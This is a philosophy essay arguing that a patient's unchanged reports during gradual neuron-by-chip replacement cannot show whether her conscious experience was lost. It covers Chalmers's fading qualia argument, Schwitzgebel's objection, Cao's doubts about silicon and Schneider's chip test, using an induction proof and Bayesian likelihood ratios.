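# Why unchanged reports during neural replacement cannot show whether experience was lost

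## The neural replacement thought experiment

In the neural replacement thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work. Philosophers have used it since about 1980 to debate whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts affect one another.

In the thought experiment, a patient lies awake on an operating table while a doctor holds up a red card and asks what she sees. She says she sees a bright red card. A surgeon then replaces one neuron in her visual system with a silicon chip. The chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did, computes what the neuron would have done with them, and passes the result to the neighbouring neurons in a form they can process. The doctor asks again and gets the same answer. The next swap puts two chips side by side, so the surgeon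 can replace the converters between them with an ordinary digital link. Signals now have to be converted back into chemistry only at the edge of the silicon patch. After about a hundred billion swaps, the patient has no neurons left, and she still says the card is bright red. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes roughly this operation, with a noisy basketball game in place of the card.

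Nobody in the room can hear any change in what she says, but people disagree about whether there is still anything it is like for her to see the card.

### The terms

*Experience* means what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel. For the patient, it is how the red card looks. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness, and they call its particular qualities, such as redness and brightness, qualia. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example. The sting of a pinched hand, a silently hummed tune and the feeling of thirst are all experiences, but the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina is not. He uses examples because researchers have not agreed on a definition based on measurement or on causes and effects. If "experience" were defined by its effects, as whatever state leads people to say that they see red,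 the patient would have it at the end of the operation by definition, and there would be no question of whether it had been lost.

A *report* is any outward sign by which she tells how things seem to her, such as a spoken answer, a written note, a press on a button marked "still red", or her account a week later of what she remembers of the operation. A *judgement* is the inner state of taking something to be so. It normally leads to a report, but she can judge that the card looks bright and keep quiet or lie about it. On a functional view of judgement, her state is a judgement because of what causes it and what it leads her to infer, say and do.

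*Introspection* is the process by which she forms judgements about her own current experience. She introspects when she judges that the card looks paler to her than it did a minute ago, but not when she judges that the card is red, because that judgement is about the card.

*Functional organisation* is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies one by listing the system's components, the states each component can be in, and the rules that determine each component's next state and the system's outputs. Each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs. The list doesn't include what the components are made of. In the patient's case, one component might be a neuron that can fire or stay quiet, though real neurons have many more than two states. Light from the card is an input to the whole system,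 and the movements of her tongue are an output. Replacing the neuron with a chip that follows the same rule leaves the organisation unchanged.

Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share a functional organisation and are in corresponding states. The second condition excludes cases like a waking person and their sleeping twin, who might share a functional organisation but do not have the same experiences. The patient after the last swap and the patient as she would have been without surgery, both awake and looking at the card, are functional isomorphs.

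That still leaves open the *grain*, or level of detail, at which the two have to match. At a coarse grain, very different systems match. If you compare only whole-body behaviour, a machine that produces the patient's answers by a quite different internal process counts as the same as her. Treating the brain as two hemispheres with a few states each also leaves out nearly everything. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to fix all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, including what it would do in other circumstances. A chip that matched its neuron on this morning's signals but would have gone wrong on others does not meet this requirement. He expects single neurons to be fine enough. If the glial cells that support them turn out to matter too, they count as components and the surgeon has to replace them as well.

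### Who told the story, and what for

The neural replacement thought experiment grew out of a debate about whether running a program could produce understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program is sufficient for thinking, and that a thinking machine would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. In his best-known example, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Some critics replied that the program might copy every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that the man could then operate a huge array of water pipes and valves arranged like those neurons, and that there would obviously still be no understanding of Chinese.

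Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's article, turned this into a replacement thought experiment. He imagined circuit chips taking over more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, you will probably keep talking exactly as you do now, except that you will "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and offered it as a reason to doubt Searle, who he complained had given no argument for tying meaning to a property too fine for any functional description to capture. This version concerns the loss of meaning, with words becoming mere noises for the speaker, and does not address whether the speaker still sees red.

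Steven Savitt continued the exchange in the same journal with a short paper, *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator* (1982), which Chalmers lists among the earlier discussions of neural replacement. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, then put the matter in terms of consciousness. He argues against Searle's claim that a system could be functionally equivalent to a human being, down to the formal structure of its neuron firings, and still lack conscious states. In Cuda's version, the replacements are homunculi, little people who take over the jobs of the neurons in a man named Fred, so the thought experiment no longer involves silicon. A homunculus has as little in common with a chip as with a neuron, so if Fred's conscious states survive the change, they can only have depended on something doing each neuron's job.

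Chalmers later extended the series much further by using homunculi, little people who do the work of the brain's components. They can grow to normal size and move outside the head, connected to the body by radio. They can then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one of them does all the work. The brain has then gradually become something very like Searle's man in his room. Anyone who thinks that the brain is conscious but the whole system of man and room is not has to say what happens to consciousness in the steps between.

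The roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea to a more practical use, as a way of moving a person into a machine. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), a surgeon replaces the brain of an awake patient with a computer simulation, layer by layer, and Moravec expected the person to survive. He treated functional equivalence as an engineering goal. His essay *After Life* compares the retina, a network half a millimetre thick with about 100 million photocells, with computer operations that perform approximately the same function, to gauge how far machines lag behind the human mind. A part that approximates the retina's function would not yet give a functional isomorph in the sense above.

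Searle gave the replacement story his own endings in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one, which Chalmers quotes, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while her voice, no longer under her control, goes on naming a red object. In another, the silicon slowly paralyses her. Searle wanted to separate experience from outward behaviour, so that keeping the behaviour would not guarantee keeping the experience.

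Chalmers argued that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person would also be conscious. If replacing neurons made experience fade, a half-replaced subject he calls Joe would be rational yet wrong about nearly everything in his own experience, which Chalmers found implausible. Schwitzgebel treats neural replacement as a prominent argument that biological detail is irrelevant to consciousness, but he rejects it, partly because the subject would give the same reports whether or not experience continued.

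Writers on both sides tell almost the same story. They agree about the operation and, at least when the parts work as intended, about what the patient says. They disagree about what happens to her experience while her brain is part neuron and part chip.

### Organisational invariance and its denial

Chalmers defends the principle of *organisational invariance*, according to which, if a system has experiences, any functional isomorph of it, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. If the principle is true, then after the last swap the patient sees the card just as she would have with her own neurons. The principle is stronger than the claim that silicon can be conscious, because it would be false if the fully replaced patient were conscious but saw blue where she used to see red.

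People who deny it may therefore hold that an isomorph's experiences could be different in kind ("inverted qualia"), or that an isomorph could have no experiences at all ("absent qualia"). The absent qualia view raises the question of whether the patient has lost something. Its usual support is an example from Ned Block, who imagined the population of China organised to realise the functional organisation of a brain and found it bizarre that a group mind should result. Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive that a mass of neurons should give rise to experience, and yet it does. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a feeling of strangeness is poor evidence. It gives no positive reason to think that the population, or the chips, would have experiences. Chalmers himself calls the result a stand-off, and he introduces neural replacement to break it.

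Anyone who believes in absent qualia has to say what patients experience partway through the replacement. One option is that experience vanishes at a single swap. The surgeon could then switch the patient's whole field of vision off and on by exchanging one neuron for a chip and back. If the surgeon replaced the neuron piece by piece, a few molecules would make the difference. Chalmers admits that nobody can disprove this, but he thinks it very unlikely because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. The other option is *fading experience*, which Chalmers calls "fading qualia", where the patient's experience fades gradually over many swaps while everything functional about her stays constant. Her experience of red might fade to a tepid pink and then to nothing, with the finer differences between the shades she experiences disappearing along the way.

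### Two senses of "possible"

Whether experience could fade like that depends on what "could" means. Something is *logically* possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is possible in a stricter sense, which Chalmers calls empirical, natural or nomological possibility, if the actual laws of nature allow it. The patient floating off the table unaided is possible only in the logical sense.

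Chalmers grants that fading experience may be logically possible. If an isomorph without experience is possible in even this weak sense, then theories that identify experience with a functional property are false. But organisational invariance is a claim about the laws of our world, and it can be true even if its denial is coherent. As Chalmers points out, we can make sense of a world without relativity, but that doesn't make relativity false in ours. Many people can likewise conceive of an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks experience, without thinking that any actual duplicate would lack it. Nor does the principle require physicalism, the view that consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes. It concerns which systems have experiences, and leaves open whether the link between organisation and experience is necessary or a contingent law like gravity.

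Being able to imagine the patient losing all experience is therefore very weak evidence that she would. The same point limits the case for the view that she would stay conscious. Chalmers presents his argument as a reason to think that denying the principle is harder to defend than one might have expected, not as a proof.

A separate worry is whether anyone could make the parts. Chalmers sets aside merely technical obstacles, such as a skull with too little room for the chips. The philosopher Rosa Cao has raised a harder problem, which Schwitzgebel takes up. A neuron's behavior depends on the lengths of its branches, on tens of thousands of ion channels, on nitric oxide that passes straight through cell membranes, and on the chemicals in the blood. A part that reproduced the effects of all this might have to be another neuron. Schwitzgebel concludes that the replacement argument probably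 presupposes something that cannot be done. Chalmers answers objections of this type by saying that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon isomorph exists, and a principle about isomorphs is unaffected. They could both be right, in which case the principle would survive but would no longer give anyone a reason to expect experience in silicon. The question about the patient then has to assume that the chips match the neurons.

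The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one after another. Surgeons put a remote-controlled artificial neuron beside each dead one, and Searle, in his Chinese room, works the controls by following a program, without knowing what they are for. By stipulation, no one else notices a difference. The case ends with the question of whether Otto will notice, and if so, when and why.

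Halfway through the operation, the patient says "bright red", as she has all morning. The doctor with the red card has the narrower question of whether anything she says would show it if her experience had been fading since the early replacements.

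## Why every report is preserved by construction

Schwitzgebel thinks that nothing she says would show it. The processes that lead up to her reports, he writes, are "guaranteed to generate the same reports" whether or not her consciousness continues, so gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of situation in which we should expect introspective reports to fail. He puts this in two sentences. Spelled out, the objection runs:

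1. Each chip responds to any signals exactly as its neuron would have done, and it starts in the state that corresponds to the neuron's state at the moment of the swap.
2. If every chip does this, the patient gives the same reports as she would have given without the operation.
3. The engineers match the chips to the neurons' signals, and the match holds whether her experience continues, fades or stops.
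4. So she gives the same reports whether or not her experience remains.
5. Reports that she would give either way cannot show whether her experience remains.
6. Therefore her unchanged reports cannot show whether she has lost any experience.

The conclusion is about what her reports can show. It doesn't imply that silicon lacks experience, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think he has shown that. In a blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he says he has argued for something close to Chalmers's view on quite different grounds. His argument is that the universe probably contains many intelligent species built very differently from one another, and that humans would be strangely lucky to be among the few made of the right material for experience.

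Someone who thinks that experience itself makes people say "I see red" will object to the third premise, because on that view a chip that left out the experience would fail to match its neuron. But we can prove the second premise, that matching chips produce matching reports, once we define "matching".

### The proof

Divide the brain into parts. At each moment a part is in some inner state *s*. It sends out signals G(*s*), which depend on that state, and it receives signals *x* from other parts and from outside the brain. Its next state is F(*s*, *x*). A chip has its own inner states *s′* and its own rules, G′ and F′. The chip matches the neuron if there is a correspondence between their states such that, whenever *s′* corresponds to *s*,

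- G′(*s′*) = G(*s*), so that both send the same signals, and
- F′(*s′*, *x*) corresponds to F(*s*, *x*) for every possible *x*, so that they stay in step.

The chip's states need not resemble the neuron's in any other way. The chip's state might be a pattern of charges in silicon, while the neuron's is a concentration of calcium.

Imagine two versions of the patient, one with a single chip and one without. At the moment of the swap, the chip's state corresponds to the neuron's, and every other part is in the same state in both versions. Suppose this is true at some moment *t*. Then every part sends the same signals in both versions. The patient's muscles receive the same commands, so the doctor hears the same words, and if the doctor's next question depends only on what she has heard and seen, she asks the same question. Every part therefore receives the same signals in both versions. So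 at *t* + 1 the chip's state still corresponds to the neuron's, and every other part is still in the same state in both versions. By induction, this holds at every moment after the swap, and the two versions of the patient say the same things at the same times.

The same reasoning applies when we replace a second neuron in the patient with one chip, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the brain being made of neurons. The patient with two chips therefore gives the same reports as the patient with one, who gives the same reports as the patient with none. If the result holds after *k* swaps, it holds after *k* + 1, so it holds after all hundred billion.

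This second induction requires the match to be exact, so that there is no discrepancy to build up. Even if each chip had only a one-in-a-billion chance of altering a report, a hundred billion chips would alter about a hundred reports.

The proof doesn't assume anything about experience or show that the swaps preserve it. This proof is easy to confuse with another induction that is about experience. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents that induction as functionalists might: replacing a single neuron is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness stays the same after each replacement, and therefore after the last. That argument assumes that each replacement leaves consciousness unchanged, which doesn't follow from the definition of a matching chip. Chalmers doesn't rely on this assumption, and he allows for the sake of argument that experience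 might fade by degrees along the series.

### A system with three parts

A very small system shows the proof at work. A sensor R is on (1) when there is red light in front of it and off (0) when there isn't. A unit M stores the value that R had a moment earlier. A speech unit plays the words "I still see red" if R and M are both on, and otherwise stays silent. M starts at 0. If the light is red, red, not red and red again, this happens:

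| Moment | R | M | Speech unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (silent) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 ("I still see red") |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 (silent) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 (silent) |

M could be a living cell that charges when R is on and holds the charge until the next moment. It could also be a two-line lookup table that sends 0 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The speech unit receives the same sequence from either, so the output is 0, 1, 0, 0 in both cases.

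Both conditions on the replacement are needed. If the table starts at 1 instead of 0, it follows the right rule from the wrong state. The system then plays "I still see red" at the first moment, when it has seen red only once, and the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0. If the replacement instead has a fault that keeps it on for good once it has been on, the first three outputs are still 0, 1, 0. The fault doesn't show until the fourth moment, when the system wrongly plays the sentence. The definition therefore requires the right response to every possible signal, including signals that do not arrive during the test.

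### Noisy neurons

Real neurons are noisy, so the same signals do not always make a neuron fire. If there is no fact about what a neuron would have done, its replacement chip can't be expected to do the same thing, but it can have the same probability of firing. Suppose cell M fails 10% of the time when it should store a 1. If the light is red at the first two moments, the system plays "I still see red" at the second moment with probability 0.9. A lookup table combined with a random-number generator that drops a 1 equally often gives the same probability.

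The general case works in the same way. Take any complete history of what the brain's parts do. Its probability is a product with one factor for each part at each moment, namely the probability that the part behaves as it does in that history, given its state and the signals reaching it. A matching chip leaves its own factors as they were, so the product stays the same. The probability that the patient says "bright red" is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories in which she says it, and that stays the same too. (If several neurons share a source of noise, such as a change in the temperature of the blood, the source has to count as one of their inputs.)

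The two versions of the patient may therefore give different answers on a particular morning. One might say "bright red" and the other "scarlet", just as a patient with all her neurons might answer differently if the same morning could be run again. Only a difference in how often the two versions give each answer would suggest that a chip had failed to match the neuron it replaced.

### Everything that counts as a report

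The proof shows that every signal leaving the brain is unchanged in content and timing, so it covers more than speech. Pressing a button marked "still red" takes a signal to the muscles of a finger. Chips that keep the neurons' pace will not make the patient hesitate longer than she would have with her own neurons, and she will not start in surprise unless she would have done so anyway. When she writes in her diary, her hand makes the same movements it would have made without the chips, and when she rereads the page, her eyes take in the same words.

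Her recollection a week later is no better as evidence, even though she has had time to reflect, because it depends on what her brain stored during the operation, and the induction covers stored states as well as outputs. The doctor also learns no more by asking cleverer questions or offering a large reward for noticing any change. Questions and offers are inputs, and the chips respond to their effects as the neurons would have.

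Since *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), Schwitzgebel has used a simple model to argue that even if the patient turned her attention from the card to her own experience, she would not pick up what the doctor's questions had missed. In the version in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022), the brain contains an introspection module that forms judgments about experience by sending queries to other regions and using their replies. Surgeons replace region B, which normally hosts the experience of thirst, with silicon. The module receives the same reply that the neurons would have sent, so the patient judges that she is as thirsty as before. If the silicon hosts no experience of thirst, she is mistaken, even though her introspection has run as it always does.

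Her reports stay the same even if nobody builds the chips to deceive her. Schwitzgebel calls this "a straightforward engineering consequence" of copying what neurons take in and send out. In the 2024 post, he compares it to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light into green, so that even someone with excellent eyesight will say the tree is green.

Schwitzgebel calls this picture of introspection a cartoon, and the brain may contain nothing like a separate module, but the proof doesn't depend on one. If introspection consists of parts of the brain affecting one another, then after the neurons that do it are replaced, those parts still affect one another as before and produce the same reports. On a functional view of judgement, her judgements stay the same too, though Schwitzgebel adds that if introspection has to be conscious, it may no longer be taking place after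 the replacement.

Chalmers accepts the prediction. He says there is no point in performing a related experiment, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and its silicon copy, because "we know what the result will be": the subject will report a constant red. Yet he expects that this report would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously. It is hard to see why, since someone who believed that the experience changed with every flip of the switch would have predicted the same report.

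Unlike the subject's reports, a scan of blood flow could easily distinguish chips from neurons. But concluding from the presence of silicon that there is no experience requires a theory of consciousness, and different theories will lead to different conclusions from the same scan. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses the term "universal substitution" for a swap that leaves all the subject's reports unchanged while changing everything a theory predicts about her experience.

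### Putting the neurons back

Perhaps the patient can't tell that anything is missing while the chips are in place, but could tell afterwards. Suppose the surgeons keep her neurons alive in a dish, later put them all back, and ask her whether the card looked different while she had the chips.

What she reports after her neurons are put back depends on the states they are put back in. While the chips were in place, they changed in response to events, as neurons do, and so stored memories of those events. If the surgeons set each neuron to the state corresponding to its chip's current state, putting it back is another swap between matching parts, and the proof applies again. She says that the card was bright red the whole time. She would say this even if she had experienced nothing since the last neuron came out, because she has the same memory she would have formed without any operation.

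The surgeons could instead return the neurons in the states they were in when they were removed. Her answers may well change. She may say that she remembers the doctor picking up the card and then nothing until now. She would report this gap even if she had seen the card in full colour throughout, because the surgeons have thrown away whatever the chips had stored.

The three-part system has the same problem. Suppose the light is red at three consecutive moments, and the table replaces M for the first two. Before the third moment, someone puts the cell back. If they charge it, because the table was about to send a 1, the system correctly plays "I still see red" at the third moment. If they put it back uncharged, as it was at the start, the system plays nothing, as though the red light had been interrupted, even though it was on the whole time.

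Replacing only the brain's visual areas doesn't help either, because the untouched memory areas would receive the usual signals from the visual chips and store the usual memories.

### Can anything match a neuron?

This argument assumes that the chips match exactly, and how strict that requirement is depends on the size of the parts being matched. If each chip matches a single neuron, every signal that passes between neurons stays the same. One could instead replace the whole visual cortex with a single device that exchanges the right signals with the rest of the brain, however it works inside. The proof still applies, with the visual cortex as a single part, but it no longer guarantees anything about what happens within that region. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that replacing parts larger than single neurons might be enough to preserve all of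 a person's behavioural capacities, which is all that Chalmers's definition requires.

In the coarsest replacement, the surgeons swap the entire brain for one device with the same inputs and outputs. The device might be an enormous version of M's table, with an entry for every possible history of inputs. With only one part to swap, the proof needs only the induction over time. Every report survives, although almost none of the original processing between the patient's ears and mouth remains. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, give a single giant lookup table as an example of a structure that someone might reasonably doubt was conscious, however well it behaved. The proof applies equally to this table and to a chip-for-neuron copy, so any reason to think the copy has experiences must come from something other than the preserved reports.

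Chalmers thinks a coarser level might also work, but he concentrates on the neuron-by-neuron version, which faces Rosa Cao's doubt about whether anything except a neuron could do a neuron's job. Her case rests partly on ion channels, diffusing nitric oxide and chemicals in the blood. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, adds that a neuron's "output" should include the changes it makes to itself, because these alter how it responds later. Reproducing those changes is the second condition in the definition of a matching chip, and the harder one to meet. A chip that sends the right pulses for an hour but doesn't change with use as the neuron would have will eventually send the wrong ones.

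It isn't clear what the chip should replace. Cao notes that the working unit may sometimes be a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, since dendrites can release transmitter locally with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. The surgeon also can't ignore cells other than neurons. Experimenters have found that in fruit flies, astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, directly control some behaviour, including the startle response.

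Cao argues that a chip may be unable to simulate all this chemistry fast enough to keep up with the neurons around it, because simulating less than a millisecond of one interaction between two proteins already takes a huge amount of computation. Even if the computation is possible in principle, the laws of nature may rule it out in the time and space available. She compares the silicon duplicate with a green one. Colour plays no part in what a brain does, but probably no collection of green materials could do what a brain does, so a green duplicate is probably impossible too.

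These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever carry out the operation. They are less conclusive about whether any possible material could replace neurons, since listing what neurons do doesn't prove that nothing else could do it. Cao's doubts also concern only the brain's functions taken together. She is agnostic or even optimistic about specific capacities in restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there and neural network models have had striking successes. Naming the colour of a card for an hour is much closer to a specific capacity than to a whole mental life, so chips might preserve the patient's answers in the operating theatre even if they couldn't preserve everything about her.

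The objection is a conditional claim that if the chips match, unchanged reports cannot show whether experience remains. This is true even if no such chips could exist. Organisational invariance is also conditional, and Cao says that her argument is compatible with it. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle is consistent with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and the like could make up a functional isomorph of a brain. Schwitzgebel's two complaints, that the reports are guaranteed and that the chips may be impossible, are also compatible with each other. If matching chips are possible, the patient's reports can't show whether her experience remains. If they aren't, she is no longer an isomorph of her former self, and her reports may change.

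### If the patient said that the red had faded

Suppose that halfway through the operation she says, "It's gone pale." Chips that match her neurons, start in the right states and receive the same inputs leave her reports unchanged. So unless the change is due to chance or to something outside her, such as a different card, some chip isn't doing what its neuron would have done.

What has happened to her experience depends on where the fault lies. If the chips in her visual cortex are sending weaker signals than the neurons did, the card may look paler to her. If the fault is in the parts that choose her words, the card may look as bright as ever while she says "pale". A worse fault could paralyse her, as in one of Searle's versions of the story. She would then give no reports, and her silence would not show whether she could still see the card. Chalmers sets the paralysis case aside because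 a paralysed patient doesn't share the organisation of the original patient, so organisational invariance implies nothing about her.

A changed report can still be good evidence that experience has changed. Chalmers observes that when experience fades in ordinary life, function changes with it. A person who is falling asleep doesn't keep judging that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. If the patient says that the card has gone pale, and the engineers find that the visual chips are running at half strength, we can reasonably believe her. But the weak signal explains her report whatever the chips are made of. If the surgeons replaced the weak chips with equally weak neurons, she would make the same complaint.

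Schneider, whose proposed test for silicon consciousness relies on such reports, makes part of this point herself. As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe her view, one failure might come from a bad connection or poor engineering, and only a long record of persistent failure would justify blaming silicon. Even that record wouldn't show that silicon can't support experience. If every chip anyone built made patients say that the colours had gone, the natural conclusion would be the one Cao drew from biology, that silicon can't do what neurons do. These patients couldn't show whether silicon that did do it would lack experience, because none of their chips would have matched the neurons they replaced.

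## How much evidence an unchanged report gives, and Schneider's chip test

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is true. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Here, the evidence is the patient's report that nothing has changed. The first hypothesis is that her experience persists through the operation, and the second is that she loses it.

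If you think there is a 0.6 probability that her experience persists, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. By Bayes' theorem, your odds after hearing the evidence should equal your odds before hearing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

With exactly matching chips, her report is the same whether or not her experience remains. If she is certain to say "nothing has changed" in both cases, the ratio is 1 divided by 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 and the probability stays at 0.6. Ten thousand patients who all say the same thing also leave the odds at 1.5, because each report multiplies them by 1. Agreement among many witnesses supports a claim when each is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false, but these patients are equally likely to make it in both cases. Noise in the neurons doesn't change this, since she is as likely to say "scarlet" on one hypothesis as on the other.

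A dentist who asks whether a patient can still feel a tooth after an injection can rely on the answer, because the anaesthetic stops the nerve signals as well as the feeling. If patients who still have feeling answer "yes" 98% of the time, and patients who have lost it answer "yes" 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 49. A single "yes" then raises the dentist's probability that the patient still has feeling from 0.6 to about 0.99. Matching chips keep all the signals going, so the surgeons can't rely on their patient's answer in the same way.

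Her unchanged report is also no evidence that she has lost anything. The chips would have made her say "bright red" whether or not she still experienced red, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and neither raises nor lowers the probability that she does. Two people who disagreed about silicon before the operation, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.1, should keep those probabilities after it.

### If a loss would sometimes show

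Real chips would probably not match exactly, so the reports might carry some information. Suppose that patients who keep their experience never report a change, but that losing it would alter the report one time in five. An unchanged report then has a probability of 1 if experience persists and 0.8 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.25. One such report raises the probability that experience persists from 0.6 to about 0.65. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.25 ten times, or about 9.3, which takes the odds from 1.5 to about 14 and the probability to about 0.93.

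The one-in-five figure only illustrates the calculation, and nobody has measured it. The calculation also assumes that the ten reports are conditionally independent, meaning that if silicon does destroy experience, one patient's report failing to reveal the loss doesn't change the probability that the next patient's will reveal it.

That assumption is doubtful when all ten patients have the same kind of chip. The one in five may instead be the chance that a loss caused by this kind of chip shows up in anyone's reports, in which case either every patient complains or none does. The probability of ten unchanged reports, given that experience has gone, is then 0.8. The ratio for all ten is 1.25, the same as for one, and the probability stays at 0.65 however many patients have the operation. If a law of nature ties experience to neurons, we would expect it to act in much the same way in everybody,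 so the second calculation seems closer to the truth. Testing ten different kinds of chip would give more evidence than testing one kind in ten thousand people.

The cause of the altered reports matters too. Suppose one chip in five has a manufacturing fault that makes the patient complain, and the fault is equally common whether or not silicon supports experience. An unchanged report then has a probability of 0.8 on both hypotheses, so the ratio is again 1.

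If both things can happen, independently of each other, an unchanged report has a probability of 0.8 if experience persists and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it doesn't. The ratio is still 1.25. But the faults weaken the evidence from a complaint. Without them, a single patient saying that the red had gone would have shown that experience was lost, because patients who keep their experience would never say that. If faults can occur, a complaint has a probability of 0.2 if experience persists and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it only lowers the probability that experience persists from 0.6 to about 0.45.

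A fault in a chip might itself take the experience away, as when weak visual chips make the card look pale. Altered reports would then go together with altered experience, so an unchanged report would be good evidence that this chip is sound, but not evidence about whether sound silicon chips support experience. It could be evidence about that only if losing the experience would change what a patient says even when her chips do everything the engineers know how to copy. That depends on whether experience causes reports, which is a separate dispute.

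### Chalmers on running the experiment

Chalmers's switch experiment seems made for this purpose, though he called it pointless because we know the result. A silicon circuit would back up at most a tenth of his brain. If silicon made a difference to colour experience, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, while he carried on without mentioning it. He also called the evidence hard to dispute, though not a proof, and expected the experiment to leave him even more convinced that experience depends on functional organisation.

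It is hard to accept both remarks. Before an experiment, your probability for a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold afterward, weighted by how likely you think each result is. If you are certain of the result, you can end up with only one probability, which must be the one you already have. So anyone who accepts the first remark should expect to learn nothing from the experiment. Chalmers is probably right that he would come out more convinced, but he would also come out more convinced if the apple had been turning blue all along, because the matching circuit keeps his convictions the same in both cases (at least on a functional view of convictions).

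Perhaps the two remarks are about different people. Chalmers knows the report won't change because he has assumed that the silicon circuit does exactly what the neurons do. A bystander who doubts that anyone could build such a circuit would be surprised by an unchanged report, and it would give her strong evidence that the circuit does the neurons' job. If she already believes that experience goes with function, she will also conclude that the subject's experience stayed the same, but that conclusion depends on her prior belief. A second bystander, who thinks that silicon might do the job without the experience, will not draw that conclusion from the same experiment.

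We could also try to save the second remark by adding the principle that people who are rational and paying attention notice large changes in their own experience. Given the principle, an unnoticed swap from red to blue is impossible, so a constant report from a subject who says what he notices would show that no swap had happened. But the operation would then be unnecessary, because we already know from the organisation of the circuit that he won't notice anything, which together with the principle rules out the swap. Chalmers argues this way in the pages before the two remarks. His argument depends on whether the principle is true, and flipping an actual switch would add nothing to it. The first remark therefore seems right, and the second is best dropped.

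### How the chip test works

The philosopher Susan Schneider does think an experiment of this kind is worth performing. Her 2019 book *Artificial You* proposes a "chip test" as a practical way to find out whether microchips can support consciousness. She has two reasons for doubting that they can. First, carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and far more compounds, which is why astrobiologists expect life to be based on carbon. If that difference matters to life, it might also matter to consciousness. Second, the human brain already does a lot of sophisticated processing without any experience, for example when a practised driver handles a car, and a brain made of chips might do all its processing that way.

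As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it, the test goes like this:

1. The surgeons choose a small part of the brain. It has to be smaller than whatever region any of the theories in play treats as the crucial basis of consciousness, so that a loss would come in manageable steps.
2. They suppress the activity of that part for a while and let a chip do its work.
3. The patient, who is awake, introspects. Is she as conscious as before, or has some part of her experience gone?
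4. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the procedure stops. If she doesn't, the surgeons move on to the next part.
5. The chips pass completely if they end up replacing the whole brain and she never detects a loss.

Schneider (2016) gave an earlier version on Schwitzgebel's blog, in which you go to a clinic called I,Brain in 2045 to have your ageing brain upgraded. If a chip makes you lose part of your visual field, she writes, "you will probably notice". Engineers could then try to make a better chip, for years if necessary.

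In *Artificial You*, a video that shares its title with the book, Schneider says that a pass would show only that machines made of such chips could be conscious in principle. They would also need the right architecture, perhaps with something that corresponds to working memory, attention and the brain stem. In the blog version, she adds that the chips in the test must be of the same material and design as those in the machine in question. She suggests that a superintelligent machine built entirely from chips that had passed might still lack consciousness, having got rid of it because it was too slow.

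She is less settled about what a failure would show. In the video, she says that ten years without a working chip would be "strong evidence" that machines built on those materials are not conscious. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future* (2018), she and Mandik say that even a long run of failures would give only some evidence, because the science might have fallen short. A reader of the blog argued that if surgeons gave you a piece of a friend's brain instead of a chip, you might find part of your own experience missing. That tissue can obviously support experience, but the experience it supported wouldn't be yours. A chip could fail for the same reason. Schwitzgebel agreed, but thought the test might still do what Schneider wanted.

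### Three qualifications

Udell and Schwitzgebel list three qualifications that Schneider makes. First, chips will not match brains at the microscopic scale, whatever engineers do, and whether they can match at the scale of larger parts is an open question. Second, one chip may fail because of the engineers' mistakes rather than its material. The third qualification concerns chips rigged to pass.

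Schneider calls these "sham qualia chips". She doesn't deny they are possible, but she thinks systematically fooling a person about her own visual experience would take a lot of extra engineering, which researchers would have to do on purpose. They would therefore know about it, and the rest of us would hopefully find out. Schwitzgebel replied that he wasn't sure a sham chip would be any harder to make than a genuine one.

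The first qualification matters most because the proof that the patient's reports stay the same applies only to matching chips. If Schneider's chips don't match, the proof doesn't cover her test. Schneider and Mandik argue that a chip without experience couldn't be a functional isomorph of the tissue it replaces. Such a chip would always differ causally from the original, they say, because it would somehow signal a defect in consciousness to other brain areas, as happens in neurological disorders. A chip rigged to block that signal wouldn't be an isomorph either, because the original tissue never had to block it.

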